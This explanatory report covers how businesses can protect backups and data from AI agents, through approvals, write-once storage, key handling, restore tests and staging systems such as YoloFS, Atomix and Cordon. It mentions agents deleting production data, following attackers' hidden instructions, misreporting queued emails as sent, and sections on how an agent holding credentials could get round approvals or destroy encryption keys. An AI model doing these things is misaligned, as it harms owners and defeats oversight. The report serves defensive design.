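Some services require a second person to approve dangerous operations. Microsoft's *About Multi-user authorization using Resource Guard* describes how this works for Azure backups. A backup administrator manages the vault, while a security administrator owns a separate object called a Resource Guard. The backup administrator needs permission on both the vault and the Resource Guard to perform a dangerous operation, such as turning off delayed deletion. The security administrator grants a temporary role and removes it afterwards.

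Microsoft's *Configure Multi-User Authorization and RBAC for backup* explains that without multi-user authorization, one person with backup administrator credentials can shorten the deletion delay if it isn't always-on, delete backup data, and remove immutability if nobody has locked it. An agent using that person's login could do the same.

The protection has gaps. Turning off delayed deletion and removing the approval requirement always need approval, but customers can exempt other operations, including deleting backup data, reducing its retention and disabling immutability. An agent that shared the administrator's login could also carry out other protected operations before the temporary role expired. The approval rule covers only the backups, so an agent can still destroy the live database without approval.

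Microsoft recommends putting the Resource Guard in a different tenant, meaning a separate directory of users, for the strongest isolation. If both administrators are in the same directory, someone who controls it could act as both.

A second approver helps only if they examine each request instead of approving it out of habit. A shop with a single owner may have no second approver. A compliance lock suits such a shop better because it blocks every request, however convincing.

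### Encryption keys

Destroying the key to an encrypted backup loses the data just as destroying the backup would. A write-once lock on the backup doesn't prevent this, because the key is a separate object with its own permissions.

AWS waits 7 to 30 days, 30 by default, before deleting a customer's key. The key doesn't work while it awaits deletion, so restores that need it can fail, but someone with permission can cancel the deletion. An agent that chose the seven-day wait would permanently destroy the backup unless someone noticed in time. The owner can set an alarm for any attempt to use the key during the wait. But that alarm may never go off if nobody tries to restore the backup, so it is safer to set one for the deletion request itself, which AWS logs.

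For air-gapped vaults, AWS recommends keys that it owns and customers can't delete. If a company must use its own key, AWS advises keeping it in another account, in a separate organisation used only for recovery. The company can't change a vault's key later.

EU data protection law gives people the right to have their personal data erased in many circumstances, but the shop can't remove one customer from a locked backup. It could instead encrypt each customer's data with a different key and destroy that key on request. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system that records agent runs and supports write-once storage, also erases data by destroying its key. If the data is under a legal hold, the system keeps the key and rejects the erasure request, under an exception in the law for legal claims.

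This creates a weakness, because anyone who can erase customers one at a time could erase all of them. The principal that destroys keys must therefore be off the agent's list, and a daily limit would reduce the damage from a mistake. A simpler option is to keep backups for a short period, such as 30 days, so that an erased customer's data disappears from them within that time. The shop would need to keep a list of erasures, repeat them after any restore, and get legal advice on whether the delay is acceptable.

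### Four designs for the shop

The table applies the independence condition to four ways of backing up the shop's orders. It assumes the agent can administer everything in the shop's main account, including the keys there. In the two separate-account designs, the vault pulls the copies and the key is in the backup account. The write-once copy has a 30-day compliance lock whose grace period has ended. "With the backup login" means the agent would first have to get administrator access to the backup account.

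| Can the agent do this? | Backup in the same volume | Snapshot in the same account | Copy in a separate account | Write-once copy in a separate account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the copy | Yes | Yes | With the backup login | No |
| Overwrite or encrypt it | Yes | Yes, by replacing it | With the backup login | No |
| Shorten its retention | Yes | Yes | With the backup login | No |
| Destroy its key | Yes | Yes | With the backup login | With the backup login |
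| Block its restoration | Yes | Yes | With the backup login | With the backup login |

Neither the backup in the same volume nor the snapshot in the same account is independent of the agent. Either can still be useful after a small mistake, and a snapshot survives some accidents that destroy the volume.

Both separate-account designs meet the condition as long as the backup login isn't on the agent's list. If the agent obtained that login, it could delete the ordinary copy within seconds. It couldn't delete the write-once copy, but it could still schedule the destruction of its encryption key or lock the owner out. Using a key owned by the provider would remove the risk of the agent destroying the key.

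If an attacker locks the owner out and prevents a restore for 30 days, the retention period ends and the attacker can delete the copy. Some blocks are easy to reverse. For example, AWS notes that disabling a server image stops restores of that backup even in a locked vault, and that enabling the image again solves the problem. But the owner first has to regain access to the account.

Restoring from a separate account may also be slower, because the data has further to travel and more people may need to approve access. The shop can keep nightly snapshots in its main account for quick repairs and use the write-once copy only when the snapshots are gone or suspect, though it then pays for both.

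### Who can start a restore

The owner, or someone the owner names in advance, should decide when to restore. The agent can ask for a restore but shouldn't have permission to run one over live data.

A restore can be safer if it leaves the current data alone. Railway puts the restored backup on a new volume and keeps the old volume in the project, detached from the service. Nothing changes for customers until someone reviews the result and clicks to deploy it. With this procedure, the shop could let a trusted employee prepare a restore and leave the final step to the owner.

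Anyone with permission to restore old data can also read it, including data that people thought they had deleted. Strunk and colleagues considered giving only an administrator access to old versions, but then the administrator would have to deal with every small accident. If users could recover their own files, an intruder with a user's password could read that user's old versions. The researchers let users choose between these two options for each file. For the shop's customer records, administrator-only access makes more sense.

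The owner also needs a way into the backup account when the main identity system is down. Many companies use a single sign-on service for everything, so an agent that removes the wrong users, or an attacker who takes over the service, can lock everyone out of the backup account too. AWS describes a case in which an attacker gains root access to the backup account. The backups remain safe, but the owner has to go through AWS Support to get back in.

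AWS's *Multi-party approval for logically air-gapped vaults* sets out a way around this, which the company has to prepare in advance:

1. The company creates a second AWS organisation for recovery, with its own directory of users.
2. It appoints an approval team there and links the team to the vault. AWS requires 3 to 20 approvers and at least two approvals for each request.
3. In an emergency, a recovery account asks for access to the vault, and the team members approve the request through a separate website.
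4. The recovery account then gets a view of the backups. It can restore from them but can't change or delete them.

Removing the team from the vault requires the team's approval, so an attacker who controls the main account can't quietly close this route. The route still works after someone closes that account, until the post-closure period ends and the backups become inaccessible. But AWS can store approval teams only in its Northern Virginia region, so other regions depend on that one. The approvers also have to notice an email and respond, possibly in the middle of the night.

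A simpler arrangement may be enough for a small company. The backup account can have its own password and physical security key, both kept offline and unconnected to the company's sign-on service. It also needs a separate recovery email address. If the agent can read the mailbox that receives password resets, the backup login should be counted among those the agent can reach.

### Why the procedure should be fixed

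Snowflake argues that recovery belongs in the platform, "not in a runbook" (a written list of steps for staff to follow). A built-in write-once copy removes some ways recovery can fail, but someone still has to choose the copy, restore it and check the result. A script or runbook lets them settle most of those details before an emergency.

The UK Ministry of Justice's *RDS Data Loss Recovery*, last reviewed in April 2026, gives a short example of how to recover when a configuration mistake makes Terraform delete a database and create an empty one in its place. Staff first connect to the database to confirm that the data is gone. They then find the recognisably named snapshot that Terraform took just before the deletion, restore it and check the data.

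Before restoring the data, staff must tell Terraform not to take a final snapshot of the empty database, because it would try to reuse the existing snapshot's name and fail. Final snapshots make this kind of deletion recoverable, so the last step of the runbook turns them back on. Without the runbook, a person or agent could easily miss that step by stopping as soon as the data reappeared, which would leave the database without this protection the next time someone made the same mistake.

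The Ministry of Justice tells staff that it has tested the procedure only for this mistake. The steps also rely on changes to a code repository and on Terraform, so they could fail if an agent had damaged either. The shop should keep its runbook and any restore script with the backup login, along with instructions for restoring without the usual repository.

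## Evidence from ransomware attacks and failed restores

Ransomware groups encrypt an organisation's data and demand payment for the key. A victim with a working backup has much less reason to pay, so these groups were destroying backups long before AI agents could. Their attacks are the best available evidence of how often backups survive someone who has valid credentials and wants to destroy them. Ordinary accidents provide further evidence, because some backups turn out to be useless even when nobody has attacked them.

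### What an intruder and an agent have in common

An intruder or an AI agent with an administrator's password can delete whatever that administrator can. *Ransomware Under Pressure* (Sadayappan, Riddle and colleagues, 2026) reviews the ransomware cases that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, handled in 2025. In about 85% of them, intruders moved between machines over ordinary remote-desktop connections, using accounts they had stolen or created. In about 10%, they targeted passwords stored in a common backup program. Intruders often disabled or deleted backups. In one case, they left the backup data in place but made it inaccessible by overwriting the operating system of the machines that held it.

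*M-Trends 2026* (Google, 2026) reports a systemic shift in 2025 towards "recovery denial", in which attackers target backup systems, identity services and the software that manages virtual machines.

Ransomware figures overstate the danger to backups from an agent's mistakes. Ransomware groups try to destroy backups, whereas a mistaken agent deletes them only if they happen to be part of whatever it is deleting, as at PocketOS. The figures are a closer guide to what an agent might do under an attacker's hidden instructions.

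Intruders also have time to look for backups and tamper with the jobs that make them. Google's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) puts the median time between an intrusion and its discovery at 14 days across all of the company's 2025 investigations, up from 11 in 2024. An agent's task may last only minutes, but an agent that administers a database keeps its credentials for months, and anyone who can steer it doesn't need to break in.

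Agents can be much faster than intruders, because they may start with the access that an intruder has to search for. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. A defence that relies on staff noticing odd behaviour over several days may catch an intruder, but it would be too slow to stop a deletion like that.

### How often attackers reach the backups

The most detailed figures come from Sophos' *The Impact Of Compromised Backups On Ransomware Outcomes* (2024). Sophos, which sells security services, paid a research agency to survey 2,974 IT and security professionals in 14 countries in January and February 2024. All worked at organisations with 100 to 5,000 employees that ransomware had hit in the previous year. Of these, 94% said the attackers had tried to compromise their backups, and 57% of the attempts succeeded, so about 54% of all the victims had their backups compromised. The success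 rate ranged from 30% in IT and telecoms to 79% in energy and utilities.

| | Backups compromised | Backups not compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Median cost of recovery | $3 million | $375,000 |
| Fully recovered within a week | 26% | 46% |
| Paid the ransom to recover data | 67% | 36% |

Losing backups probably doesn't explain the whole eightfold difference in cost. Sophos acknowledges that organisations with poorly protected backups may also have weak defences elsewhere, and so have more to rebuild. Respondents could also report only the attempts they knew about.

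Other surveys also found that ransomware attackers usually target backups. In a survey sponsored by Object First and published in April 2025, 96% of organisations hit by ransomware in the past two years said the attackers had targeted their backup data at least once. Veeam (2025) surveyed 1,300 organisations, and 89% reported attacks on their backups, according to Object First's *Summary of the Veeam Ransomware Trends Report 2025*. Object First sells backup storage and Veeam sells backup software, so both benefit from high figures.

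Two recent surveys give mixed evidence on whether recovery is getting better. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) surveyed 2,158 victims in the first quarter of the year. Among those whose data the attackers encrypted, 66% used backups to recover it, up from 54% a year earlier. A survey by the analyst firm Omdia, published by Object First (2026), was less encouraging. In February and March, Omdia questioned 700 people at organisations with 1,000 to 9,999 employees. Only 39% of the organisations attacked had recovered at least three quarters of their data, down from 57% in 2024. The Sophos report has no new figure for attempts on backups, but it found that 79% of attacks began with an attempt to steal or use someone's login.

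Both could be right, since Omdia surveyed larger organisations on average, and a victim that says it restored from backup may have recovered only some of its data. The second reason matters more to an owner.

### Claims files and police records

Insurers and police see individual cases, so their records depend less on what a respondent remembers. At-Bay, a US cyber insurer that also sells security services, covers 186 of its ransomware claims in *Backup Breakdown* (2023). Although 92% of its customers said they had backups, only 63% of the claimants recovered data from them and 31% tried and failed. At-Bay couldn't classify the other 6%. Its *Report Reveals Businesses Fail to Recover Backup When Hit by Ransomware* (2023) adds that those who failed were three times as likely to pay the ransom.

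Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, in *Ransomware Economics*, used cases from the Dutch police and an incident-response firm from 2019 to 2022. They recorded the state of the backups for 391 victims:

| State of the backups | Victims | Share that paid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 104 | 27% |
| Existed, but nothing was recoverable | 78 | 58% |
| Partly recoverable | 87 | 28% |
| Fully recoverable | 122 | 11% |

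Of the 287 victims that had backups, 43% could recover everything and 27% could recover nothing. Victims that could recover nothing from their backups paid the ransom about twice as often as victims without backups. Meurs and colleagues suggest that organisations with valuable data are more likely both to keep backups and to pay, so this difference doesn't show that a failed backup causes payment.

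Paying is an unreliable way to get data back. In *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox*, a later paper on the same incidents, Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues (2025) found that 3 of 119 paying victims never received a key. Another 8 received a key that at first didn't work or only partly worked. At least 9 faced another demand after paying, and almost all of them had no usable backup. Even a perfect restore can't undo data theft, which was confirmed or suspected in about 77% of the cases Sadayappan and colleagues studied.

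A proven ability to restore seems to matter more than having a backup. Cyentia Institute's *Mitigating Ransomware's Impact, Vol. 1* analyses 1,288 investigations by the response firm Arete. Victims that had shown they could recover were 19.7% less likely to pay a ransom than those that "had backups". StorageNewsletter reports that 98% of organisations in Veeam's survey had a written plan for ransomware, but only 44% had included checks on their backups.

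### GitLab, January 2017

GitLab runs an online service where programmers store and discuss code. Its *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) gives an unusually frank account of a data loss that involved no attacker.

GitLab kept its database on two servers, a primary and a secondary. The secondary held a continuously updated copy and could take over if the primary failed. On the evening of 31 January, heavy load made the secondary fall behind, and the primary had already discarded log entries that the secondary still needed. GitLab wasn't archiving the log, so it couldn't recover those entries or restore the database to a chosen point in time. Engineers had to empty the secondary and copy the whole database from the primary again.

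The copying program appeared to hang. An engineer suspected that leftover files were the cause and, at about 23:30 UTC, deleted the database directory again, this time on the primary by mistake. The engineer stopped the command a second or two after noticing, but it had already removed around 300 GB.

On paper, GitLab had several ways to recover:

| Method | What the engineers found |
|---|---|
| Daily database export to Amazon's S3 storage | The storage was empty |
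| Daily disk snapshots in Microsoft's Azure cloud | On for some file servers, off for the database servers |
| Copy on the secondary server | Engineers had just deleted it |
| Daily snapshot for loading the test environment | It worked, but was almost 24 hours old |

The exports had failed because the export program was version 9.2 and the database was version 9.6. Each failure triggered an email, but the receiving mail server rejected it because it lacked the required authentication, so nobody knew. GitLab had left the Azure snapshots off because it assumed the other methods were enough.

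The damage was smaller because an engineer happened to have taken an extra snapshot by hand at about 17:20 that day, to load fresh data into the test environment. GitLab restored the database from that copy. The test environment used cheap, slow disks, and copying the data back took around 18 hours.

GitLab lost the database changes made between 17:20 and either 23:30 or midnight (its post-mortem gives both end times). The company estimated that it lost about 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 user accounts. The code was on other servers and survived.

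The day before the incident, one attempt to restore GitLab's daily export would have shown that there was nothing to restore. Without that test, staff could have pointed to the export and promised to lose no more than 24 hours of work. The owner of a backup doesn't know what it guarantees until somebody has restored it. GitLab said nobody tested the backups because nobody was responsible for doing so.

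### What a restore test has to measure

A restore test that only confirms the database starts checks very little. It should first check that the data is complete by comparing it with figures from outside sources, as after a real loss. The copy that GitLab restored had no webhooks, the settings that make the service notify other systems, because GitLab strips them from test data. Engineers had to recover them from a second copy of the snapshot. For the online shop, the test would cover product photos, tax settings and encryption keys as well as orders.

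The restored data must also agree with systems that nobody rolled back. Some GitLab projects still had their code but no database record, and the company could rebuild only basic versions of them, without the discussions. It also moved its numbering forward by 100,000 so that new items wouldn't reuse the numbers of lost ones. The shop needs a similar step, because if the payment company has already charged a customer for order 8,215 and the restored database has no record of it, the shop could give the next customer the same number.

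A restore test should measure the time from the alarm until customers can order again, using a full-sized copy on the disks the shop would use in a real recovery. A test on a small sample would not have revealed GitLab's 18-hour recovery time. In Omdia's survey, 64% of organisations had suffered an outage longer than their recovery target.

Recovery time should include the time it takes to find the right backup. The University of Cambridge's *GitLab Data Loss Incident Report* describes a data loss on the university's own GitLab installation in March 2019. Staff discovered a more recent backup about an hour after the incident, by which time the database histories had diverged. They restored it to a separate system, while the production site remained without almost 22 hours of data.

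Finally, the test should succeed without the normal administrators' credentials, which may not work in a real emergency. Someone other than the usual administrator should run it from a clean machine, using only the backup login and the offline instructions. If that person has to ask the administrator for a password, the test has revealed a gap, even if the data is restored.

The restored copy needs its own network with no route to customers or suppliers. Otherwise it may resend last week's emails when it starts.

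### What 20 successful tests establish

Suppose the shop runs 20 restore tests and all of them succeed. If each restore has a chance *p* of failing, the chance of 20 successes in a row is:

(1 − *p*)²⁰

For *p* = 14%, this is 0.86²⁰, or about 4.9%. Twenty consecutive successes would therefore be unlikely if the true failure rate were 14% or higher, so the owner can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 14%, which is still roughly one failure in seven. Getting the limit below 5% takes 59 consecutive successes, and getting it below 1% takes 299, or about ten months of nightly tests. If one of the 20 tests had failed, the limit would be about 22%.

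The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. Twenty restores of the same snapshot in one afternoon are closer to a single test, because a fault in that snapshot would affect all of them. A software upgrade can also make old results irrelevant.

The tests must also match the conditions of a real emergency. Twenty restores by the usual administrator on quiet mornings don't show how often restores would fail on a night when the sign-on service is down. They show even less about an attack, because an attacker looks for the one step that will always fail rather than causing failures at random. For attacks, the owner needs the permissions review that the independence condition is based on.

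### Binding rules and official advice

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires most financial firms to keep backups and to test their backup and restore procedures periodically. Firms that restore data on their own systems must use ones that are physically and logically separate from the source. Firms must also check the integrity of the restored data. These duties apply whatever caused the data loss, so they cover a bank whose AI agent deletes a database as well as one that criminals attack. The act's article on backups doesn't specifically require write-once storage.

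The General Data Protection Regulation applies to the customer records of even a small shop if it operates in the EU. Where appropriate to the risk, the shop must be able to restore access to personal data promptly after an incident and must regularly test its security measures, but it can choose how.

NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, is mandatory for US federal agencies and voluntary for most other organisations. It calls for backups and, on systems where a failure would do serious harm, for tests of those backups. An optional control requires two people to authorise the deletion of a backup. The NIST storage draft by Chandramouli and Hibbard, which is advisory, recommends separate credentials for recovery copies.

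The ransomware guide from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recommends keeping offline, encrypted backups and regularly testing their availability and integrity in a disaster scenario. It mentions immutable storage but urges caution, because a wrong setting can be expensive. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has published principles for making cloud backups resistant to ransomware. Under these principles, backups should withstand destructive commands, attackers should not be able to lock the customer out completely, and older versions should remain restorable when later ones are corrupt.

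Official guidance specifically on agents is newer and less exact about storage. Singapore's voluntary framework for agentic AI, published in January 2026, treats the reversibility of an agent's actions as a factor in its risk and suggests human approval before irreversible ones, such as permanent deletion. In the same month, NIST's AI centre requested information from the public on how far developers had got with undoing or rolling back agents' unwanted actions. The EU's AI Act is binding, and its requirements for high-risk systems include a way for a person to stop them, but stopping a system doesn't restore data it has already deleted.

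## Built systems: holding an agent's changes until someone accepts them

Staging keeps an agent's changes apart from the real data until someone accepts them. The owner can therefore reject bad changes before they damage the data, rather than restoring it from a backup afterward. The step that makes staged changes final is called a commit.

Developers already have ways to undo an agent's edits, but these have gaps that led researchers to build something new.

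### What Git and built-in undo features miss

Git tracks only chosen files inside a project folder, as Zhong and colleagues point out. The project's settings often exclude large data files and files containing passwords. Git stores its history in an ordinary folder named `.git`, which an agent can delete or overwrite.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, measured some of these gaps while testing their own staging system. They scripted five agent failures, tried to undo each one in several ways, and checked whether the work could then continue. Each method had 15 trials:

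| Method | Median number of differences left behind | Work could continue |
|---|---|---|
| Git restore | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset, then clean | 0 | 12 of 15 |
| Cordon | 0 | 15 of 15 |

The restore and reset commands left behind new files that Git wasn't tracking. Cleaning removed those files but didn't repair file permissions that the agent had changed. Cleaning is also risky, because it deletes any new file the user hasn't yet added to Git.

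A database outside the project is a bigger gap. In *Returning to Development States*, Graviet and Shah (2026) gave new agents an earlier agent's half-finished work on a task that needed such a database. Agents that received only the changes recorded by Git failed all five attempts, while agents that received a snapshot of the whole machine succeeded in four of five. Graviet works for Daytona, which sells the machines used in the test, and the researchers designed the task to show this difference. But the result follows directly from the database being outside the project, where Git did not record it.

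The undo features in agent products also have gaps. Claude Code's undo misses changes made by shell commands. Anthropic notes that it also skips files that are linked to another location, leaving their current contents in place. IBM says that its coding agent, Bob, saves the project before file edits but not automatically before commands. According to Nous Research's *Checkpoints and rollback*, Hermes Agent saves before a fixed list of destructive commands, such as `rm` and `mv`, but a Python script that deletes files isn't on that list. Cline's *Checkpoints* describes a more thorough approach, in which the agent saves the project's files every time it runs a command or edits a file.

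Even frequent checkpoints can be incomplete. Docker's *Snapshots* states that Docker Agent's snapshots exclude new files larger than 2 MiB and everything outside the agent's working folder.

The agent can often reach these copies, as it can Gemini CLI's. By default, Docker keeps them in a hidden folder in the user's home directory. Hermes Agent keeps every project's checkpoints in one shared store, also in the home directory, so a single shell command could delete them all.

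### How YoloFS stages files

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS as a layer on top of the computer's existing filesystem, the part of the operating system that stores files and finds them by name. YoloFS runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which ordinary programs can't alter. The harness starts each of the agent's commands inside this layer. The agent sees what looks like the whole computer and can edit or delete files as usual, but the real files don't change until the user commits the edits and deletions.

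YoloFS uses three structures to do this:

- The file store is a folder holding the contents of every file that the agent has changed or created. Each file has a number instead of its usual name.
- The override tree lists the paths where the agent's view differs from the real disk. Each entry points to a numbered file in the store, to a real file at another path, or to nothing.
- The journal is a file to which the kernel adds a record whenever the override tree changes. The kernel only ever adds to the end.

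When the agent opens a file, the kernel looks in the override tree and uses the real disk if it finds no entry.

Suppose the online shop's agent deletes `prices.csv`. The kernel marks that path as pointing to nothing and adds a deletion record to the journal, containing the path and what it pointed to before. The file no longer appears when the agent lists the folder, but it is still on the real disk. If the user commits, YoloFS's command-line program deletes the real file. If the user aborts, YoloFS clears the override tree, the file store and the journal.

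Next, the agent renames a 4 GB file from `photos.zip` to `photos-2025.zip`. OverlayFS, a standard Linux filesystem that other staging systems use, would first copy all 4 GB into its staging area. YoloFS points the new path to the file's existing location, marks the old path as pointing to nothing, and records the rename. It copies no data, and the real file gets its new name only at commit. If the agent swapped the names of two files, the commit program moves them through temporary names so neither overwrites the other.

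### Snapshots for the agent, commit for the user

After each command, YoloFS adds a snapshot marker to the journal and shows the agent which files the command changed. If the agent later writes to a file staged before that marker, YoloFS puts the new contents in a new file and keeps the old one. An agent that notices damage can "travel" back to an earlier marker. The command-line program then replays the relevant journal records to rebuild the override tree as it was at that marker.

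Travelling back adds a record to the journal and erases nothing, so the agent can return to the work it abandoned. The user can also review that work, so the agent can't hide a mistake by undoing it.

Undoing an agent's changes can't make it forget a password it has read, so YoloFS lets the user set read and write rules for each path. These rules apply to any command that accesses the path. By default, YoloFS asks the user before a command accesses their home directory. If the user doesn't answer in time, YoloFS denies access.

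Only the user can commit or abort the agent's changes, or edit these rules. The kernel enforces this by checking which filesystem is at the root of the requesting program's folder tree. For the agent's commands, that filesystem is YoloFS, so the kernel rejects their requests.

### Tests of YoloFS

Zhong and colleagues wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. In one, for example, a code checker deleted source files. They ran Claude Code with the model Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without YoloFS, the damage happened in 10 tasks. In the remaining task, the agent took the program apart, saw what it would do and asked the user.

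With YoloFS, the agent noticed the damage and rolled it back in 8 of the 11 tasks without being told to look for it. In one task, a formatting tool rewrote two source files and deleted two documents. The agent saw this in the list of changes, returned to the previous snapshot, and then read the tool's script and called it destructive.

The agent accepted the damage in the other 3 tasks because it looked like part of the job. A deployment script copied the source code and deleted the original, an installer replaced settings with defaults, and a repair program reset two configuration files. These changes were still staged, so the user could have rejected them. Zhong and colleagues count all 11 tasks as successes for YoloFS. But preventing the damage in those 3 would have required someone to reject changes that the agent had seen and considered normal, and the test had no human reviewer. The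 projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which made unexpected changes easier to spot than in a large project.

Another test used 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file. Claude Code succeeded in 99% of them with YoloFS and 98% without it. YoloFS reduced the average number of interruptions per task from 0.9 to 0.4. OpenAI's Codex did equally well without YoloFS, with 100% success and 0.4 interruptions. The count includes only requests the agent had to wait for, so it leaves out the time a user would spend on the final review.

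YoloFS slows work only slightly. Reads and writes to a staged file ran within 2% of the speed of the ordinary Linux filesystem. In a realistic job that involved building the Linux kernel several times, YoloFS added 3.5 seconds, all spent committing more than 100,000 files.

YoloFS works only on Linux and stages only files. If the shop's agent changes the orders database at the cloud provider, the change takes effect at once. YoloFS keeps the staged files on the same disk as the originals, so it is not a backup. A commit replaces the old files with the new ones, and an owner who regrets accepting the changes needs a copy from somewhere else.

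### Atomix: holding tool calls

The shop's agent also sends emails and issues refunds, which a filesystem can't stage. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, apply staging to tool calls. For each tool, a developer writes an adapter, a short piece of code that every call to the tool passes through. The adapter names the data that the call touches and puts its effect into a class:

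| Class | Example | When the call runs | If the task fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bufferable | Writing a local file | At commit | Atomix discards the call |
| Reversible | Reserving a hotel room | At once | Atomix runs a compensation, such as a cancellation |
| Irreversible | Sending an email | At commit | Atomix discards the call |

In the paper's example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, and then emails a confirmation. The bookings go ahead immediately and return real confirmations, while Atomix holds the email. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations in reverse order and discards the email, though the hotel may still charge a cancellation fee.

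When a call is held, the agent receives only a notice that the call is in a queue. Holding therefore suits actions whose results the agent doesn't need for its next step. It also creates a new way for an agent to misreport its work, since the agent might tell a customer that an email has gone out while the email is still in the queue.

Atomix groups calls that belong together into a transaction. Before it commits one, it has to know that no earlier work on the same data is still in progress. Each transaction *T* has a number *e*(*T*) that gives its place in the order. Each piece of data *r* has a counter called a frontier, which reaches a given number only after every lower-numbered transaction that touches *r* has finished. Atomix commits *T* only if:

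frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every *r* that *T* read or changed

It also cancels and retries *T* if another transaction has changed the data since *T* read it. If one of the shop's agents cancels an order while another is updating its delivery address, the second agent can't commit a change based on the old version.

These rules keep transactions in order but don't check whether an action is right. Atomix commits without human involvement, and in one test it committed all 22 invalid actions. After the researchers added a check just before commit, it committed none of them. An owner could require human approval at the same point.

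### How well Atomix held emails back

Mohammadi and colleagues tested the gate with an agent task that ended in an email. They made the transaction fail for five reasons, such as a timeout or outdated data, and ran 100 trials of each. Atomix correctly released none of those 500 emails, and it delivered all 500 emails in a matching set of valid transactions.

A system that relied only on compensation sent 400 of the 500 invalid emails. One that restored a checkpoint and reran the task sent 200, because the rerun could send the email again. Two older transaction methods sent none, but they needed about 30 and 50 lines of special code for each tool, compared with 17 for an Atomix adapter.

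The advantage was much smaller for ordinary failures. On a benchmark of retail customer-service tasks, the researchers injected faults into 30% of tool calls. Atomix completed 57% of 30 tasks cleanly and checkpoint replay completed 53%, a difference too small to show which is better. The other methods completed at most 7%.

All of this depends on correct labels. When the researchers gave the email tool the wrong class, the gate never closed and 300 of the 500 invalid emails went out. They also tested several kinds of labelling mistake separately, with 200 trials of each. A wrong class let 17 irreversible effects through, and a missing compensation let 35 through, though Atomix raised an alert for these. Describing the affected data too narrowly led to 66 conflicts. Only overly broad descriptions failed safely, because they just made other tasks wait.

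An owner can hold every call to an unclassified tool, which is the cautious default in Waghmare and Sufi's scale of reversibility. That doesn't help with a misclassified tool, so it would be worth having a second person check the label of any tool that sends, pays or deletes.

Atomix also can't make two irreversible actions succeed or fail together. If a transaction contains two payments, the first may go through and the second may fail. Atomix then records which payment went through and leaves the operator to handle the rest.

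### Cordon: checking the whole task before commit

Cordon stages everything an agent does during one task and checks it as a whole. File changes go into a private copy of the workspace, and external actions such as messages go into an outbox. Cordon also records which results influenced which later steps.

Chen and colleagues describe an agent that investigates an outage by reading logs that happen to contain an API key, then summarises them and drafts a message to the team. Each step looks reasonable, but the summary may carry the key out of the company. Cordon can trace the message back to the logs and stop it before it leaves the outbox.

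The researchers built 45 risky workflows by combining nine types of existing defence with five types of risk. An unprotected agent carried out the harmful action in all 45. Simplified versions of existing defences stopped 14, missed 26, and detected 5 only after the harm was done. Cordon stopped all 45 before the changes were committed.

One of these risks resembles the incidents in which agents destroyed data. A clean-up command deleted many files in a folder where the agent was allowed to work, so an ordinary sandbox would have permitted it. Cordon staged the deletions and had the complete list before any of them was final. The list exceeded the limit in Cordon's policy, so Cordon discarded all the deletions.

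Chen and colleagues designed the workflows around risks that Cordon tracks, so a perfect score shows that the mechanism works on those risks but is little evidence that it works on others. On ordinary tasks from two public benchmarks, Cordon didn't reduce the agent's success rate. When a person approved every request in the risky workflows, the average task took 31.4 seconds instead of 25.6.

Cordon relies on a declaration of what each tool reads, writes and sends, so a tool that a developer has wrongly declared harmless might act immediately. Chen and colleagues did not test what happens when declarations are wrong. Cordon gives shell commands extra protection by running them on the private copy and blocking their network access unless the declaration includes it. If a tool's effects can't be declared, Cordon either rejects the call or only records it. Rejecting the call is safer because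 a record can't undo its effects.

### The case for letting the agent undo its own work

An agent may take hundreds of steps in a task. If it had to wait for a person after every mistake, much of the benefit of using it would disappear. Undoing a step can also be more reliable than asking the agent to repair the damage.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to build a catalogue of image files, six of which were deliberately broken for testing. The agent ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the broken files with valid ones. Without an undo, the agent made new broken files, but their contents didn't match the originals and it failed the task. With AgentRewind, it went back to the moment before the command, recovered the original files and tried again with the right setting.

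AgentRewind saves the agent's conversation and project files together each time the model makes a decision. An agent that seems to be stuck chooses an earlier point and writes a note about what went wrong. The system restores the files and conversation from that point and adds the note. On 82 long engineering tasks, AgentRewind raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%.

Most of the benefit depended on restoring the files. When the system restored the conversation but not the files, success fell to 43.9%, well below the rate with no undo, probably because the agent's understanding of the project no longer matched the disk. Success was 65.9% when it restored the files but not the conversation, and 51.2% without the notes.

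Graviet and Shah found much less benefit from returning to a saved state. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 five programming tasks, with five runs of each and a fixed budget per run. Starting again from scratch solved 17 of the 25 runs, while continuing from saved snapshots solved only 6. The snapshots often contained a plausible mistake that the new agent kept building on, and the new agent didn't know what the earlier one had learned. AgentRewind's notes address the second problem, and its tests had no fixed budget, which may explain much of the difference.

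After each attempt, AgentRewind's benchmark also gave the agent feedback on which requirement it had failed. In everyday work, an agent often gets no signal that it has deleted the wrong file.

### The case for keeping the undo with the operator

An agent can only undo damage that it recognises. In the YoloFS test, it accepted 3 of 11 harmful changes as normal, even though it had a list of them. An agent following an attacker's hidden instructions has no reason to roll back, or might do so to remove a security fix. AgentRewind restores only project files, so it can't reverse anything the agent did to a remote service.

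Operator-run rollback works in all these cases as long as the copies and the authority to restore them are out of the agent's reach. It is slower, because someone has to notice the problem, find the right copy and log in. It may also discard good work along with the bad.

An owner can have both by letting the agent move freely between staged states while keeping control of everything final. In the shop, this could work as follows:

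1. The agent works on the website's files inside YoloFS and on a test copy of the database. It can go back to earlier snapshots whenever it likes.
2. Emails and refunds wait in an outbox.
3. When the agent has finished, a fixed procedure copies the real files and database to the separate backup account.
4. The owner reviews the changes and commits them with a login that the agent can't use. For the database, this means running a script that the agent has written and tested on the copy.
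5. If the changes turn out to be wrong, only the owner can restore the backup.

The third step protects against a bad decision in the fourth. It uses extra storage and adds some delay, so the shop might do it only for changes that delete or overwrite data.

### Who could bypass each system

| System | Who makes changes final | What the owner has to trust | Who could bypass it |
|---|---|---|---|
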